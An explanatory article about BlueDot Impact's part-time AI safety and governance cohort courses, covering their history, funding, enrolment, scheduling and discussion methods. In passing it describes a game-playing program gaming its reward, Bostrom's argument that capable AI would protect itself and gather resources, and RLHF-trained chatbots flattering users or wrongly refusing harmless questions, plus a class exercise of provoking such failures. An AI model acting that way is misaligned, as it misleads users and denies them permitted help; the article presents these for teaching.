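# Part-time cohort courses on AI safety and AI governance for working professionals

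## What the courses are and how they began

Part-time cohort courses on AI safety and AI governance are short introductions, usually online and free or cheap, for people who are working or studying. Each cohort of about five to nine people reads the same material every week, then discusses it on a video call led by a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in Cambridge, England, is the largest provider. Some of its facilitators, called Teaching Fellows, are paid staff who each lead several cohorts.

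Cohort courses meet weekly, whereas a learner can start a self-paced course at any hour and drop it without anyone noticing. BlueDot Impact also offers a self-paced course, which is free, takes 90 minutes and is meant for complete newcomers. Full-time fellowships require a much larger commitment. The Deep Field Fellowship, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, brings people to San Francisco for eight weeks and covers their flights, housing and food. A cohort course takes 25 to 40 hours in all, so nobody has to leave a job for it, but it also provides less than a fellowship. The governance course, for example, includes no full-time research placement, according to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

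BlueDot now runs its courses in two formats. Part-time cohorts take one unit a week for several weeks, while intensive cohorts take the same units one a day and finish within about a week.

### The subjects

Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, often by rewarding whatever scores well on some measure. This can go wrong in two ways. The measure may fail to capture the aim, as when a program rewarded for points in a racing game learns to circle for points and never finishes the race. Or the measure may be sound, but the system still learns some other goal that also earned reward during training. Ngo (2021), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, assigned a week of reading on these two problems, called outer and inner alignment. That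 week also covered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a highly capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

AI governance means the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people develop and use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. BlueDot Impact limits its governance course to decisions about frontier systems and AGI, and warns applicants that it does not teach corporate compliance or company rules on using AI at work. The organisation also teaches biosecurity, the defence against pandemics and biological attacks, and its headcounts and budget include that work.

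### From a reading group to monthly courses

The courses began as a way to fix a struggling reading group in Cambridge that discussed AI safety papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. In *BlueDot Impact*, an employer profile on the job board Impactpool, the founders recall ideas scattered across the internet, no courses and few people to talk to. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, arranged the material by week. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, ran the programme. A small first round in early 2021 prepared leaders of local AI safety groups to facilitate later rounds.

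By October 2021, the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world, according to Ngo. The organisers grouped participants by their existing knowledge of machine learning and safety, and each group of four to six met for an hour and a half a week. The course began with a learning phase of reading and discussion, followed by a project phase in which participants spent several weeks on their own projects. The course covered governance in a single week near the end.

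AI governance soon had its own course. Late in 2021 the organisers published *AI Governance Course*, a call for participants in an eleven-week online programme of reading, discussion and a project, at two to four hours a week. The later timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* correctly dates the organisation's expansion into governance and biosecurity to 2023, but the governance course predates that expansion.

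The team behind the earlier rounds left Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and founded BlueDot in August 2022 solely to run courses. Its call for the alignment round of February to April 2023, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, advertised eight weeks of discussion and a four-week project, at about four hours a week so that people could take part alongside full-time work or study.

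BlueDot Impact spent much of 2023 improving how it ran its courses. At the start of the year, it reports, the courses were on a static web page, staff could not tell who had done the reading or reliably track who had attended, and moving one student to another cohort took five to ten minutes of manual work. By December, software handled all of this. BlueDot had also redesigned the alignment course, designed a new governance course and piloted a pandemics course with 100 medical, public health and synthetic biology professionals. With the same number of staff, it could launch a course every month, whereas a launch had previously taken four to five months. It planned to launch courses monthly in 2024, though its timeline dates monthly courses to 2025.

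The present range grew out of a rethink in 2025. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on tests of coding and mathematics. BlueDot's staff concluded that their courses were too narrow for what was coming, interviewed more than 50 experts, and laid out a new set in BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*. In November 2026 the organisation was taking applications for four cohort courses:

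- AGI Strategy, where most people start, takes 25 hours over five units and gives an overview of where AI is heading and what could steer it (BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*).
- Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours over six units and expects a basic grasp of how developers train language models (BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*).
- Frontier AI Governance takes about 40 hours over six units.
- Biosecurity deals with biological threats, including those that AI makes easier to create.

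Project work, once the last phase of every course, has become a separate course for people who have finished the technical one.

### How BlueDot expects the courses to work

In early 2024, BlueDot Impact explained its reasoning in terms of three aims, which were to find great people, motivate and equip them, and connect them to opportunities. The first aim led to the part-time design. People who could make a large difference to how AI turns out probably already have demanding jobs, so BlueDot kept every course to about five hours a week for two to three months. Participants weigh the arguments for taking a risk seriously, learn ways to assess it, and get an overview of the field. The discussions let them test their opinions and make contacts, and also give them a reason to do the reading, because the rest of the cohort expects it.

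BlueDot Impact cares more about what graduates do after a course than about the teaching itself, because graduates who don't act on what they learned do not advance its mission. Staff therefore work with recruiters looking for candidates among the alumni. In its mid-2024 funding appeal, *Case for support 2024–2026*, BlueDot wrote that it shares data with partners such as the AI developer Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, to help them spot promising people.

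The first step matters a great deal because twenty-five or even forty hours is too little time to teach anyone machine learning or public policy from scratch. Participants need to arrive with a useful skill, and the course can at most help them apply it to AI safety or governance.

BlueDot Impact also increasingly hopes that graduates will leave their jobs, though the courses still fit around one. The 2024 appeal was mainly about training "influential decision-makers" in industry and government, who could act from the posts they already held. Two years later, BlueDot describes its work as finding people who could help and supporting them "to work full-time on the most important problems", and it offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to those who want to leave a job and change field. This reflects its view, set out in *Startup studio*, that the full-time AI safety workforce, which it put at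 about 2,000, should reach 100,000 by 2030.

### Who pays, and why participants do not

Philanthropic grants pay for nearly all of this, and for most of BlueDot's history they came from a single source, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, records the first grant as $2,009,000 in June 2022, two months before BlueDot's official founding. For 2023, Good Ventures lists £300,000 in June (*BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*) and £1,220,321 in July (*BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)*), together about $1.9 million.

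The mid-2024 appeal was for $5 million to cover the period to 2026. In August Open Philanthropy recommended £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years. The grant may have been reduced later. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a third-party copy of the funder's database entry, lists it at $2,468,511 after a change in February 2025. That is about half the original, which would make sense if a new grant replaced the second year, but the entry doesn't include a reason. The next grant was $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. BlueDot's timeline lists $25 million in funding in 2025.

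The five grants total about $34.6 million, or $32.1 million if the 2024 reduction is right. By February 2026, BlueDot reported having raised $34 million since 2022, so more than 90% had come from Open Philanthropy. In its current description of itself, BlueDot Impact puts the total at $71 million, so about $37 million has arrived since then, from donors the description does not name. Not all of the money goes on teaching, since BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants to other people and also runs in-person programmes.

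The only known figures for the cost of a place come from BlueDot Impact's 2024 fundraising appeal. BlueDot expected its spending per student to fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024. The appeal also asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 to put 400 students through one course, or $500 to $1,000 per student. Both figures are projections made to raise funds, and they predate today's shorter courses.

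BlueDot considered charging fees. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a staff member's review of one round, Jones (2024) gives two reasons. Fees would make the organisation less dependent on grants, and they would show whether participants valued what they got. He and his colleagues asked people what price would be so low that they would doubt the course's quality, and what price would be so high that they would not buy. The low figures ran from $10 to $500 and the high ones from $85 to $2,000. Many people's ranges did not overlap, so any single fee would have been unsuitable for some people, including many who could have been strong participants.

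Charging upfront was harder because applicants did not yet know what the course was worth. Former participants told the interviewers that they would have paid much more had they known, but most applicants named far lower sums. Jones points out that former participants did not have to pay the sums they named, so the higher figures may not be real offers. A fee would also have kept out several of the most promising applicants, especially civil servants and students, who earn less than technology workers and cannot get an employer to pay. BlueDot had good reason to care about this because it hoped to train government officials. Jones does not give the number of interviews, and they are better evidence that a fee would deter some people than of how many it would deter. BlueDot decided against charging upfront, and its courses remain free.

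### How many people have taken them

BlueDot Impact publishes many totals and labels them differently. Besides the documents above, it gives figures in an older version of its governance course page, *AI Governance*, and in a plain-text guide to its website.

| Date | Total | What BlueDot calls them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | over 2,000 | graduates of its AI safety courses | BlueDot Impact, blog |
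| Mid-2024 | 2,000 | people trained | BlueDot Impact, funding appeal |
| 2025 | about 5,000 | people trained, biosecurity included | BlueDot Impact, course plan |
| December 2025 | over 6,000 | alumni | BlueDot Impact, course page |
| April 2026 | over 7,000 | people trained | Impactpool |
| July 2026 | over 5,000 | professionals trained | BlueDot Impact, website guide |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 | alumni | BlueDot Impact, home page |
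| December 2026 | over 10,000 | alumni | BlueDot Impact, course page |
| December 2026 | 12,000 | people trained | BlueDot Impact, same page |

The guide's July 2026 figure of 5,000 is almost certainly out of date, as it matches the count from 2025. The guide also still lists the headquarters in London, although BlueDot moved them to San Francisco in 2026, and gives $35 million as the total raised.

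BlueDot Impact's figure of 12,000 people "trained" is probably a newer count of the same thing as its figure of 10,000 "alumni", with the pages that give 10,000 out of date. "Alumni" could mean only people who finished, but one page describes the 10,000 both as people BlueDot has "trained" and as people who "have taken" its cohort courses. If both figures count the same thing, neither is a count of people who finished. BlueDot does not explain how it counts someone who takes two courses, which matters more now that it encourages people to begin with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

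BlueDot's timeline lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The 400 probably belong to a round that opened in January 2022, before BlueDot existed. If each figure covers one year, the total is 4,800, close to the 5,000 that BlueDot reported in 2025. The figures fit the older documents less well. They add up to only 1,300 by the end of 2023, when BlueDot was already reporting more than 2,000 graduates, and the 2024 appeal gives 800 people for 2023, not 900.

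Growth has also been uneven. In mid-2024 BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people that year and 5,000 in 2025. It reports beating the first target, but its course page gave a total of just over 6,000 in December 2025, which would leave little more than 1,000 for all of 2025, the year it rebuilt its courses. Either the page was months out of date or BlueDot missed its second target by a wide margin. Most of the increase since then, some 4,000 to 6,000 people, came in 2026.

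## Fitting a course around a full-time job

BlueDot Impact courses take four to seven hours a week, depending on the course and year. Since 2023, their length in weeks has changed more than their weekly workload.

| Course | Date | Weeks | Hours a week | Total hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Early 2023 | 8 of discussion, 4 of project | about 4 | about 48 | BlueDot Impact, call for participants |
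| Governance | 2024 | 8 of discussion, 4 of project | about 5 | about 60 | *AI Governance Course* |
| AGI Strategy | Late 2026 | 5 | 5 | 25 | BlueDot Impact, course page |
| Technical AI Safety | Late 2026 | 6 | 5 | 30 | BlueDot Impact, course page |
| Frontier AI Governance | Late 2026 | 6 | 6–7 | about 40 | BlueDot Impact, course page |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 are rough, since they are the weekly hours multiplied by twelve weeks. Participants in the 2024 governance course could spend as long as they liked on their projects.

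The courses are shorter now mainly because BlueDot moved project work into a separate course. Without the project weeks, the 2023 alignment course took about 32 hours and the 2024 governance course about 40. Frontier AI Governance also takes about 40 hours, but over six weeks instead of eight. Each week's live discussion still lasts two hours, but preparation has grown from two or three hours to four or five. The increase may be recent, because BlueDot's website guide listed the course at 25 hours in July 2026, although other parts of that guide were out of date.

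The full technical route takes longer than it did in 2024. BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking AGI Strategy before Technical AI Safety, and the separate project course adds about 30 hours, so all three take about 85 hours. A busy person can earn a certificate after the first 25 hours and take the next course when work allows.

BlueDot Impact has some evidence that longer courses lose people. In June 2024 it added an eighth weekly discussion to its alignment course, and attendance at the last discussion was 67%, compared with 71% in the March round. BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* says the extra week probably caused the drop. But the difference is small and the two rounds had different participants, so something else may have caused it.

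### A sample week

Each week, AGI Strategy requires three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call. In spring 2026, BlueDot Impact listed the three parts of the second unit, on what drives AI progress, at 30, 65 and 80 minutes, or just under three hours in all.

Suppose an office worker's cohort meets on Thursdays from 7 to 9 pm. She could read the first part of the reading on the train on Monday, the second at home on Tuesday evening, and the third during two 40-minute lunch breaks on Wednesday and Thursday. The course would take up two evenings and leave the weekend free. Frontier AI Governance requires another one to two hours of preparation, so she would probably need a third evening or part of a Saturday.

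Participants could not get very far ahead before a busy period at work, at least on BlueDot Impact's 2024 courses. BlueDot revised the material each week in response to feedback and promised to have the final version ready only a week before each discussion, according to its May 2024 guide, *How flexible is my time commitment on BlueDot courses*.

### How cohorts get their meeting times

After accepting applicants, BlueDot asks for their weekly availability and builds each timetable from it. On the March 2024 alignment course, people confirmed their places by submitting their availability. Some marked blocks too short to use, such as one free hour for a two-hour discussion, and Jones reports that BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks.

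Software then searches for a time that suits the participant, five to seven other people with similar knowledge of the subject, and a facilitator who knows more than they do. BlueDot sends everyone in the new cohort calendar invitations for the weekly time. A participant who doesn't like the time can move permanently to another cohort.

Applications for the March 2024 course closed on 7 February, and the first discussion took place 20 days later. For the June course, BlueDot cut the gap to 15 days. It considered giving people longer to send their availability but decided that a short wait between applying and starting mattered more. This schedule leaves little time for someone who has to rearrange shifts or childcare, though BlueDot sent 86% of its March decisions to participants within two days of the deadline.

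In the March round, 93% of confirmed participants attended their introductory session. That is a good result for the scheduling, but it excludes accepted applicants who never sent their available hours.

People who work from nine to five will mostly offer evenings and weekends, so the matching software will place them in cohorts that meet then, as long as a facilitator is also free. BlueDot told applicants to the 2024 governance course that their slot could be in the evening or at a weekend. On its current course pages, BlueDot lists no particular hours, but says it runs many groups across time zones and will "try our best" to find one that fits.

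The system works less well for people with few free hours. In July 2024 Jones wrote that BlueDot Impact had struggled to find cohorts for some people because they had offered such limited hours or sent them so late. BlueDot's May 2024 guide had told applicants that finding a time "shouldn't be an issue" because participants and facilitators lived all over the world. People on rotating shifts probably find it hardest, since they may not be free at the same time every week.

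### Switching cohorts

BlueDot Impact expected participants to attend every week. In *Policies*, an older set of rules for its courses, it told people who could not make their usual discussion to join another group that week. Anyone who missed the week entirely was supposed to ask their facilitator for help catching up. On the March 2024 course, software removed people who missed two discussions in a row, but a bug caused it to remove some others too.

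Course weeks run from Sunday to Saturday, which makes it easier for people who work on weekdays to switch cohorts. Someone who can only attend at weekends and is away on Sunday can join a cohort that discusses the same unit the following Saturday. If the week began on Monday, both days would fall on the same weekend and that person would miss the unit. Someone kept late at work on a Wednesday can look for a place on Thursday, Friday or Saturday. In 2024, participants could choose from 10 to 30 other cohorts, depending on the size of the course.

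BlueDot received 1,052 switching requests during the March 2024 course, though one person could make several. Staff had to step in on 15% of them, or about 158. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* gives five to ten minutes as the time staff used to spend on each switch when they handled them manually. At that rate, all 1,052 requests would have taken staff 88 to 175 hours, and the 158 would have taken 13 to 26 hours.

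The true burden on staff was probably greater, because the requests that reached them were the difficult ones, usually from people who could not attend any session the software offered. Staff then had to choose between a full cohort and one whose members knew much more or much less about the subject. The software also broke at one point, and at other times loaded so slowly that people could not see their options, which added to the work. The 15% therefore partly reflects bugs rather than awkward schedules.

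BlueDot later required people to explain why they couldn't use an automatic switch, and manual requests fell considerably. Jones acknowledges that some people may have skipped the discussion instead, but he thought the change was worth it for the staff time it saved.

Switching groups also makes cohorts less stable. When BlueDot Impact interviewed people on its June 2024 alignment course, some said their new groups had welcomed them and started the discussion without long introductions. Others felt less connected to the new people and were more reluctant to offer answers. One person was disappointed to see their own cohort shrink as members switched or dropped out.

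Participants can also lose their meeting time if their cohort shrinks. BlueDot usually capped cohorts at eight or nine people. When attendance fell unevenly during the June course, it disbanded some cohorts that had become very small. Their members had to join other groups, and some had to change their meeting time, which is a problem for someone who has arranged a job or childcare around Thursday evenings. Participants and facilitators told BlueDot that this was frustrating. BlueDot later said it was probably a mistake to give one cohort little warning and no chance to carry on.

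BlueDot has fixed one disruption caused by the course rather than by participants' jobs. In March 2024 it put people into new cohorts for the project phase, so that those with similar projects could help one another. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* reports that the move confused people, separated them from groups they knew and led to more manual cohort switches, so from June BlueDot kept cohorts together.

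Jones thought the March course struck about the right balance between flexibility and stability. A larger course makes this balance easier to keep, because more groups meet at any given hour and staff can close a small cohort and still offer its members a place in another.

### How busy participants prepared

BlueDot Impact's June 2024 interviews give the best picture of how people studied alongside a job. Almost all the interviewees were already very busy, and they prepared in very different ways. Some set aside the same hours every week, while others read whenever they found time. Some finished several days early and others just before the discussion. One person asked for a reminder one day before the discussion because three days was too early to be useful.

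One participant's manager agreed to let them spend a day a week on the course as professional development, an arrangement few employees could expect. The course took about five hours a week, so they would have been able to do all of it in working time.

Audio versions of the readings let participants study while doing something else. Some listened while exercising, though others sat down to listen and took notes. In the March round, participants also told BlueDot they liked being able to read on their phones on public transport. One person with a disability said the audio versions made it possible to take part, and another said the same about doing the reading at their own pace.

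Nearly everyone interviewed did the required reading every week, and many said they felt they owed it to their cohort or to the BlueDot staff. Few did the optional reading. Work got in the way of the extra effort some people wanted to make. One participant had been sending the facilitator questions on the material before each discussion, which helped a lot, but stopped as pressure at work increased.

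These accounts come only from people who had finished the learning phase. BlueDot also invited several who had dropped out, but none replied. The interviews therefore show how some people combined the course with a job, but not how many failed to, or whether those who dropped out had less time, less flexible employers or less interest.

Some participants on BlueDot Impact's June course complained that technical readings often took longer than the listed time. BlueDot accepted that it needed to revise its estimates, but noted that no single figure would suit everyone, because reading time depends on how much a person already knows and how carefully they read. Participants complained most about the difficulty of the week on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and several wanted to spread it over two discussions.

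Most interviewees asked AI models to explain difficult papers in simpler language. The explanations were sometimes wrong, particularly when the interviewees had not uploaded the paper, and they discovered the errors only during the discussion. Someone new to machine learning should therefore treat the advertised hours as a minimum, especially on a technical course.

### Part-time and intensive formats

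The intensive version of AGI Strategy covers one unit a day and takes five hours a day for five days. Frontier AI Governance takes six to seven hours a day for six days, which is close to a full working week.

*AI Governance Fast-Track* describes a five-day governance course that BlueDot Impact offered in six rounds in January and February 2025. BlueDot said the course took about 15 hours and could fit around full-time work or study. The daily schedule of two hours' reading and a 90-minute discussion adds up to 17.5 hours. Doing three and a half hours after work for five days is possible but tiring. People also had very little notice, because applications closed on a Thursday, decisions went out by Friday and the course began on Monday.

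BlueDot Impact no longer suggests fitting the intensive format's five hours a day around an eight-hour job. It now recommends that format to people who "can clear a week" and the part-time one to people with other commitments. In practice, the intensive format suits people between jobs, students on holiday, and employees who can take annual leave or persuade their employer to release them. It may also suit someone who can free up one week but whose job is unpredictable for the rest of the year.

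Missing a day is a much bigger setback on an intensive course. Someone who catches flu during a part-time course may miss one discussion, or none if they recover in time to join another cohort before Saturday. On an intensive course, they could miss most of the units. Even one missed day is hard to make up, because the next unit begins the following morning. The 2025 fast-track course required participants to attend all five discussions to receive a certificate. However, an intensive participant needs only one quiet week, while a part-time participant has five or six weeks in which a deadline or a work trip can interfere.

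Research on American community colleges helps show which of these effects is larger. Many of these colleges now teach a semester's material in about half the usual time, and three studies have compared the results with those of full-length courses. All three used records of hundreds of thousands or millions of course enrolments and adjusted statistically for differences between students, subjects, colleges and teachers, rather than assigning students to a format at random.

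*Fast, Flexible Paths for Students* (Linden, 2026) reviews three studies of shortened courses. All three found higher pass rates overall, but it made a large difference whether the teaching was in person or online. Shortening an in-person course raised the pass rate by 2.2 percentage points in California and 2.8 in Virginia. Shortening an online course lowered it by 1.7 points in California and 1.9 in Virginia, though the Virginia result was not statistically significant.

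The third study, *Fast Track to Success* (Matheny, Dell and colleagues, 2025), compared courses of six to eight weeks with courses of 14 to 16 weeks in Tennessee. It did not separate the effects for online and in-person courses. Students in the shorter courses were 4.9 percentage points more likely to pass and 3.2 points less likely to withdraw, compared with a withdrawal rate of 6.5% in full-length courses. The researchers also interviewed 44 students, 27 teachers and 13 other staff. Many students had not known how long a course was when they chose it, which makes it less likely that the better results came from stronger students picking shorter courses.

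The interviews suggest that pass rates were higher in the condensed courses both because students took fewer courses at a time and could concentrate on them, and because some teachers marked less strictly when everyone had less time. Students found it harder to recover from an absence, and they disagreed about whether the faster pace brought classmates closer together. Teachers worried that students would forget more. One student, a single mother with a full-time job, wondered why everything felt so rushed and learned only in her second week that her course was condensed.

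Easier marking does not seem to explain the whole effect. Students in Virginia who took a shortened course in person were 3.6 percentage points more likely to take and pass a later course in the same field, which would be surprising if they had learned less. Those who took one online were 1.6 points less likely to.

BlueDot's courses are online, so the online results seem more relevant, and they give no reason to expect an intensive course to work better. But the comparison is weak. College students often study online at their own pace, whereas BlueDot participants have to join live discussions with the same small group, which is closer to attending a class. BlueDot also shortens its course far more, from five weeks to five days, whereas colleges roughly halve the length of theirs. And BlueDot doesn't grade its participants, so it has no direct equivalent of a higher college pass rate.

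The finding about concentration applies best, but only to people who take the week off work. A college student on a shortened course usually drops some other courses for a while. Someone who takes an intensive BlueDot course while working full-time has to keep up with the faster pace without having more attention to give the course. Older students, who are more likely to have jobs and families, also benefited less from shortened courses in two of the three states. In Virginia, the pass rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for students aged 25 and over, about half the gain for younger students. In Tennessee, it rose by 4.5 points for older students and 5.2 for younger ones.

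## What happens in a discussion group

Participants study the material alone, then work on it together during the call, a format teachers call a flipped classroom. One person on BlueDot Impact's June 2024 alignment course compared it to learning a language, with the readings as vocabulary lists and the calls as the place to use the words.

The eight-week reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) also meets weekly in small sections, but its organisers set no work between meetings.

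### Before the call

Much of the reading is short. One part of BlueDot Impact's current technical unit *Training safer models* has three readings that take about 35 minutes in total. They cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to make chatbots behave well. In outline, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer.

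Participants then answer questions in writing. For BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, a governance exercise, they spend 50 minutes reading about two plans for governments that manage to cooperate. Plan S would halt frontier AI development, while Plan A would let it continue under safety conditions, with checks on compliance. The same team wrote up both plans and recommends Plan A, so BlueDot also assigns a summary of a treaty proposed by MIRI, a research institute that argues for a shutdown. Participants trace how each plan is supposed to lead to a good outcome, then look for the condition that is hardest to meet and the most serious way the plan could fail. They may reject both plans, but must then name an assumption the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it.

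By the last unit, the discussion has moved to participants' own plans. In BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants spend one to two hours writing about what they now believe, what needs doing, and what they could do about it given their skills, location and tolerance for financial risk. They also decide how they would spend a $1 million grant and choose one action to take within 30 days. They then share what they wrote with their cohort and ask for the strongest argument that their plan is wrong.

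The facilitator also prepares for each session, which takes about three hours and includes reading the participants' exercises, according to BlueDot Impact's 2026 job advert *Facilitator*.

### Inside the call

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* has a minute-by-minute schedule for every call on the March 2024 alignment course. In the first meeting, an icebreaker, participants had several six-minute conversations in pairs, agreed on rules for later discussions, and wrote down what they would consider a great outcome from the course.

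The weekly discussions lasted an hour and 50 minutes. Participants worked in a shared Google document with a row for each person, and they usually wrote their answers before anyone spoke. Each call opened with 15 to 20 minutes on questions from the reading. Two longer activities followed, with a five-minute break between them, and the last 15 minutes were for takeaways and feedback.

Most activities moved from writing alone to talking in pairs, then to discussion with the whole cohort. The second session, for example, had about 20 minutes of silent reading and writing, 24 minutes in pairs and 49 minutes with everyone. If eight participants and a facilitator share the 49 minutes equally, each speaks for five or six minutes, compared with 12 minutes each in pairs. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that people in larger cohorts wanted more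 time in breakout rooms, while people in smaller cohorts wanted more group discussion. The difference in speaking time may explain this.

In that second session, participants had five minutes to vote on six statements, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", based on their gut reactions. They then worked in pairs to find the beliefs behind their disagreements. The activity only works if people disagree, and the first cohorts to try it agreed too much. Jones tested other statements during the week and still thought the statements needed to be more controversial. In the sixth session, participants voted on policies, including a ban on private American organisations training models 100 times larger than GPT-4.

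In teach-swap-explain, each participant researches a different case before the call. Suppose one studies the program that went in circles to score points in a racing game. She has seven minutes to teach the case to a partner without looking at her notes. He asks questions until he can explain from memory what the program was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the failure was one of outer or inner alignment. Then he teaches her his case. When the full group meets again, the facilitator may ask him to explain the racing program, and his partner says whether he got it right.

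BlueDot Impact banned notes because of the testing effect, the finding that people remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. Participants consistently named teach-swap-explain as one of their favourite activities in the March and June rounds. They liked going deeper into one subject, and knowing that someone would rely on them made them do the research.

In the third session, participants tried to make a chatbot fail. They started with a list of ten known problems with RLHF. For instance, a chatbot may repeat the user's opinions back to them, or refuse to answer "where can I get coke" because it confuses the drink with cocaine. Each person guessed at the cause of one problem, compared guesses with a partner, and looked for a fix with a different partner. They then had seven minutes to reproduce a problem in a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. BlueDot's staff had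 reproduced eight of the ten with ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2024. Models have changed so much since then that anyone reusing the plan would probably need new examples.

Two other activities were new that spring. In the fifth session, participants browsed concepts that Anthropic researchers had identified inside a language model and looked for any that the researchers might have misinterpreted. In the first session, they role-played a crisis in which a secretive company was about to release an AI that could do many remote jobs. Nobody outside the company knew except the cohort, who had 24 hours to act. Halfway through, they learned that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to use it.

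Most people found these activities engaging, but some doubted that the crisis was realistic, and Jones revised it. A later participant, z0u (2024), describes thinking through what appears to be a similar scenario, including a theft by a hostile state, and then raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 50%. The exercise can evidently persuade people, but this does not show whether the second estimate is more accurate.

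### What good facilitators do

Facilitators are there to ask questions. The 2026 advert rules out people who prefer lecturing and calls for those who can challenge participants, some of whom may know their own fields well.

Participants BlueDot Impact interviewed from its June 2024 course liked facilitators who gave them time to think, summed up their points clearly, and turned to anyone who had been quiet for a while. They also liked facilitators who let a good discussion run over a little and cut a weak one short. Some facilitators encouraged critical thinking by asking whether AI companies' claims were true. Others impressed participants by suggesting papers for their projects, or commented on what participants had written in the shared document. A good icebreaker also helped, because participants were more willing to risk a wrong answer when they knew others were new to the subject too.

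Jones also thought that discussions were more productive when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked why it might fail or whether it was a good idea. He did not test this in a trial, but it is plausible because a newcomer can object to almost any proposal, whereas improving one requires understanding how it works. The current exercise on Plan S and Plan A still consists largely of finding weaknesses, although participants also consider what both plans would need in place before a crisis.

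### From single cohorts to Teaching Fellows

In the early rounds, facilitating was a small side job. Reynolds writes in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that he took the course in 2021 and was then offered paid work facilitating one cohort in both 2022 and 2023.

In early 2023, BlueDot asked two academics, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, to redesign its facilitator training. They describe the result in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*. Facilitators attended two 90-minute online sessions, a week apart, and did one to two hours of preparation. According to Saeri and Noetel, BlueDot's facilitators already knew the subject but needed some teaching skills.

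Saeri and Noetel then adapted the training for community organisers in Australia and New Zealand. They taught a cycle in which the facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks someone, listens, builds on the answer and sums up. Afterwards, participants rated their own confidence about half a point higher on a five-point scale. But only nine people completed the first survey and seven the second. Their confidence in asking questions, the method's central skill, rose least. BlueDot's own facilitators may have responded differently.

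BlueDot made a bigger change in June 2024, when it created the Teaching Fellow role. Facilitators had usually led one or two cohorts. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* offered £4,900 to £9,600 for 16 weeks of work with five to ten cohorts, at 15 to 30 hours a week. That comes to about £20 an hour, and the hours included improving the curriculum and talking to participants individually. Applicants for a similar post, BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, had to run a practice session in which the interviewers played the participants.

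BlueDot Impact created the role because it had noticed that facilitators with several cohorts tended to teach better, give more useful feedback on the curriculum and do more to help participants afterwards. Practice may explain this, or the best facilitators may take on more cohorts, in which case giving someone more groups would not make them better. BlueDot gave no figures that would show which is true.

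Pay per session has since become simpler. In 2026, BlueDot offered $250 for a session with one cohort and $150 for the same session with each additional cohort, because most of the preparation is already done. A facilitator leading two cohorts through the five sessions of AGI Strategy would earn $2,000. BlueDot also pays facilitators to mentor participants and expects them to watch for promising people. Each cohort on its governance course now has a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance.

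### What participants said they gained

After the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot sent a survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who had dropped out. An open-ended question asked what they had found most valuable. Jones reports that 63% of responses mentioned the resources and exercises, 50% the group discussions, 24% contact with other participants, 20% the facilitators, 15% completing a project and 7% career guidance. He does not give the number of responses. Some people who did not mention the discussions may still have valued them.

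The high share for resources fits participants' ratings of individual readings during the course. Required readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings, and videos scored slightly higher than text. Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a reading too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers.

Someone studying alone can get much of this, because BlueDot's current readings are open to anyone with a free account. The discussions require joining a cohort, and people on the June course said they helped them understand the material, meet others and keep up with the reading. One experienced interviewee had studied an older version of the curriculum alone and regretted not starting with the facilitated course. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* (2026), software engineer dtennant wrote that the discussions made the ideas stick better than solo reading and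 kept the work on track through a busy few weeks. Both had finished at least the learning phase, so they are more likely than most participants to have enjoyed the calls.

### What went wrong

Calls depend on people turning up, and cohorts often shrink. In the March survey, 2% of responses included complaints about other participants' attendance. One person remembered only two or three regulars and would have liked four to six.

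Unprepared participants also spoiled some activities. One interviewee from the June course disliked teach-swap-explain because others had barely researched their cases. Sometimes two people had picked the same case because nobody had coordinated, so they had nothing new to teach each other.

Pairs in breakout rooms sometimes got stuck on technical questions because neither partner knew the answer. Some interviewees found that the rest of the cohort didn't know either, and that the facilitator was the best person to ask. Under the March plans, facilitators were supposed to visit the rooms during the hardest topics and put people in threes if necessary. But a cohort of eight splits into four pairs, and the facilitator can only help one pair at a time.

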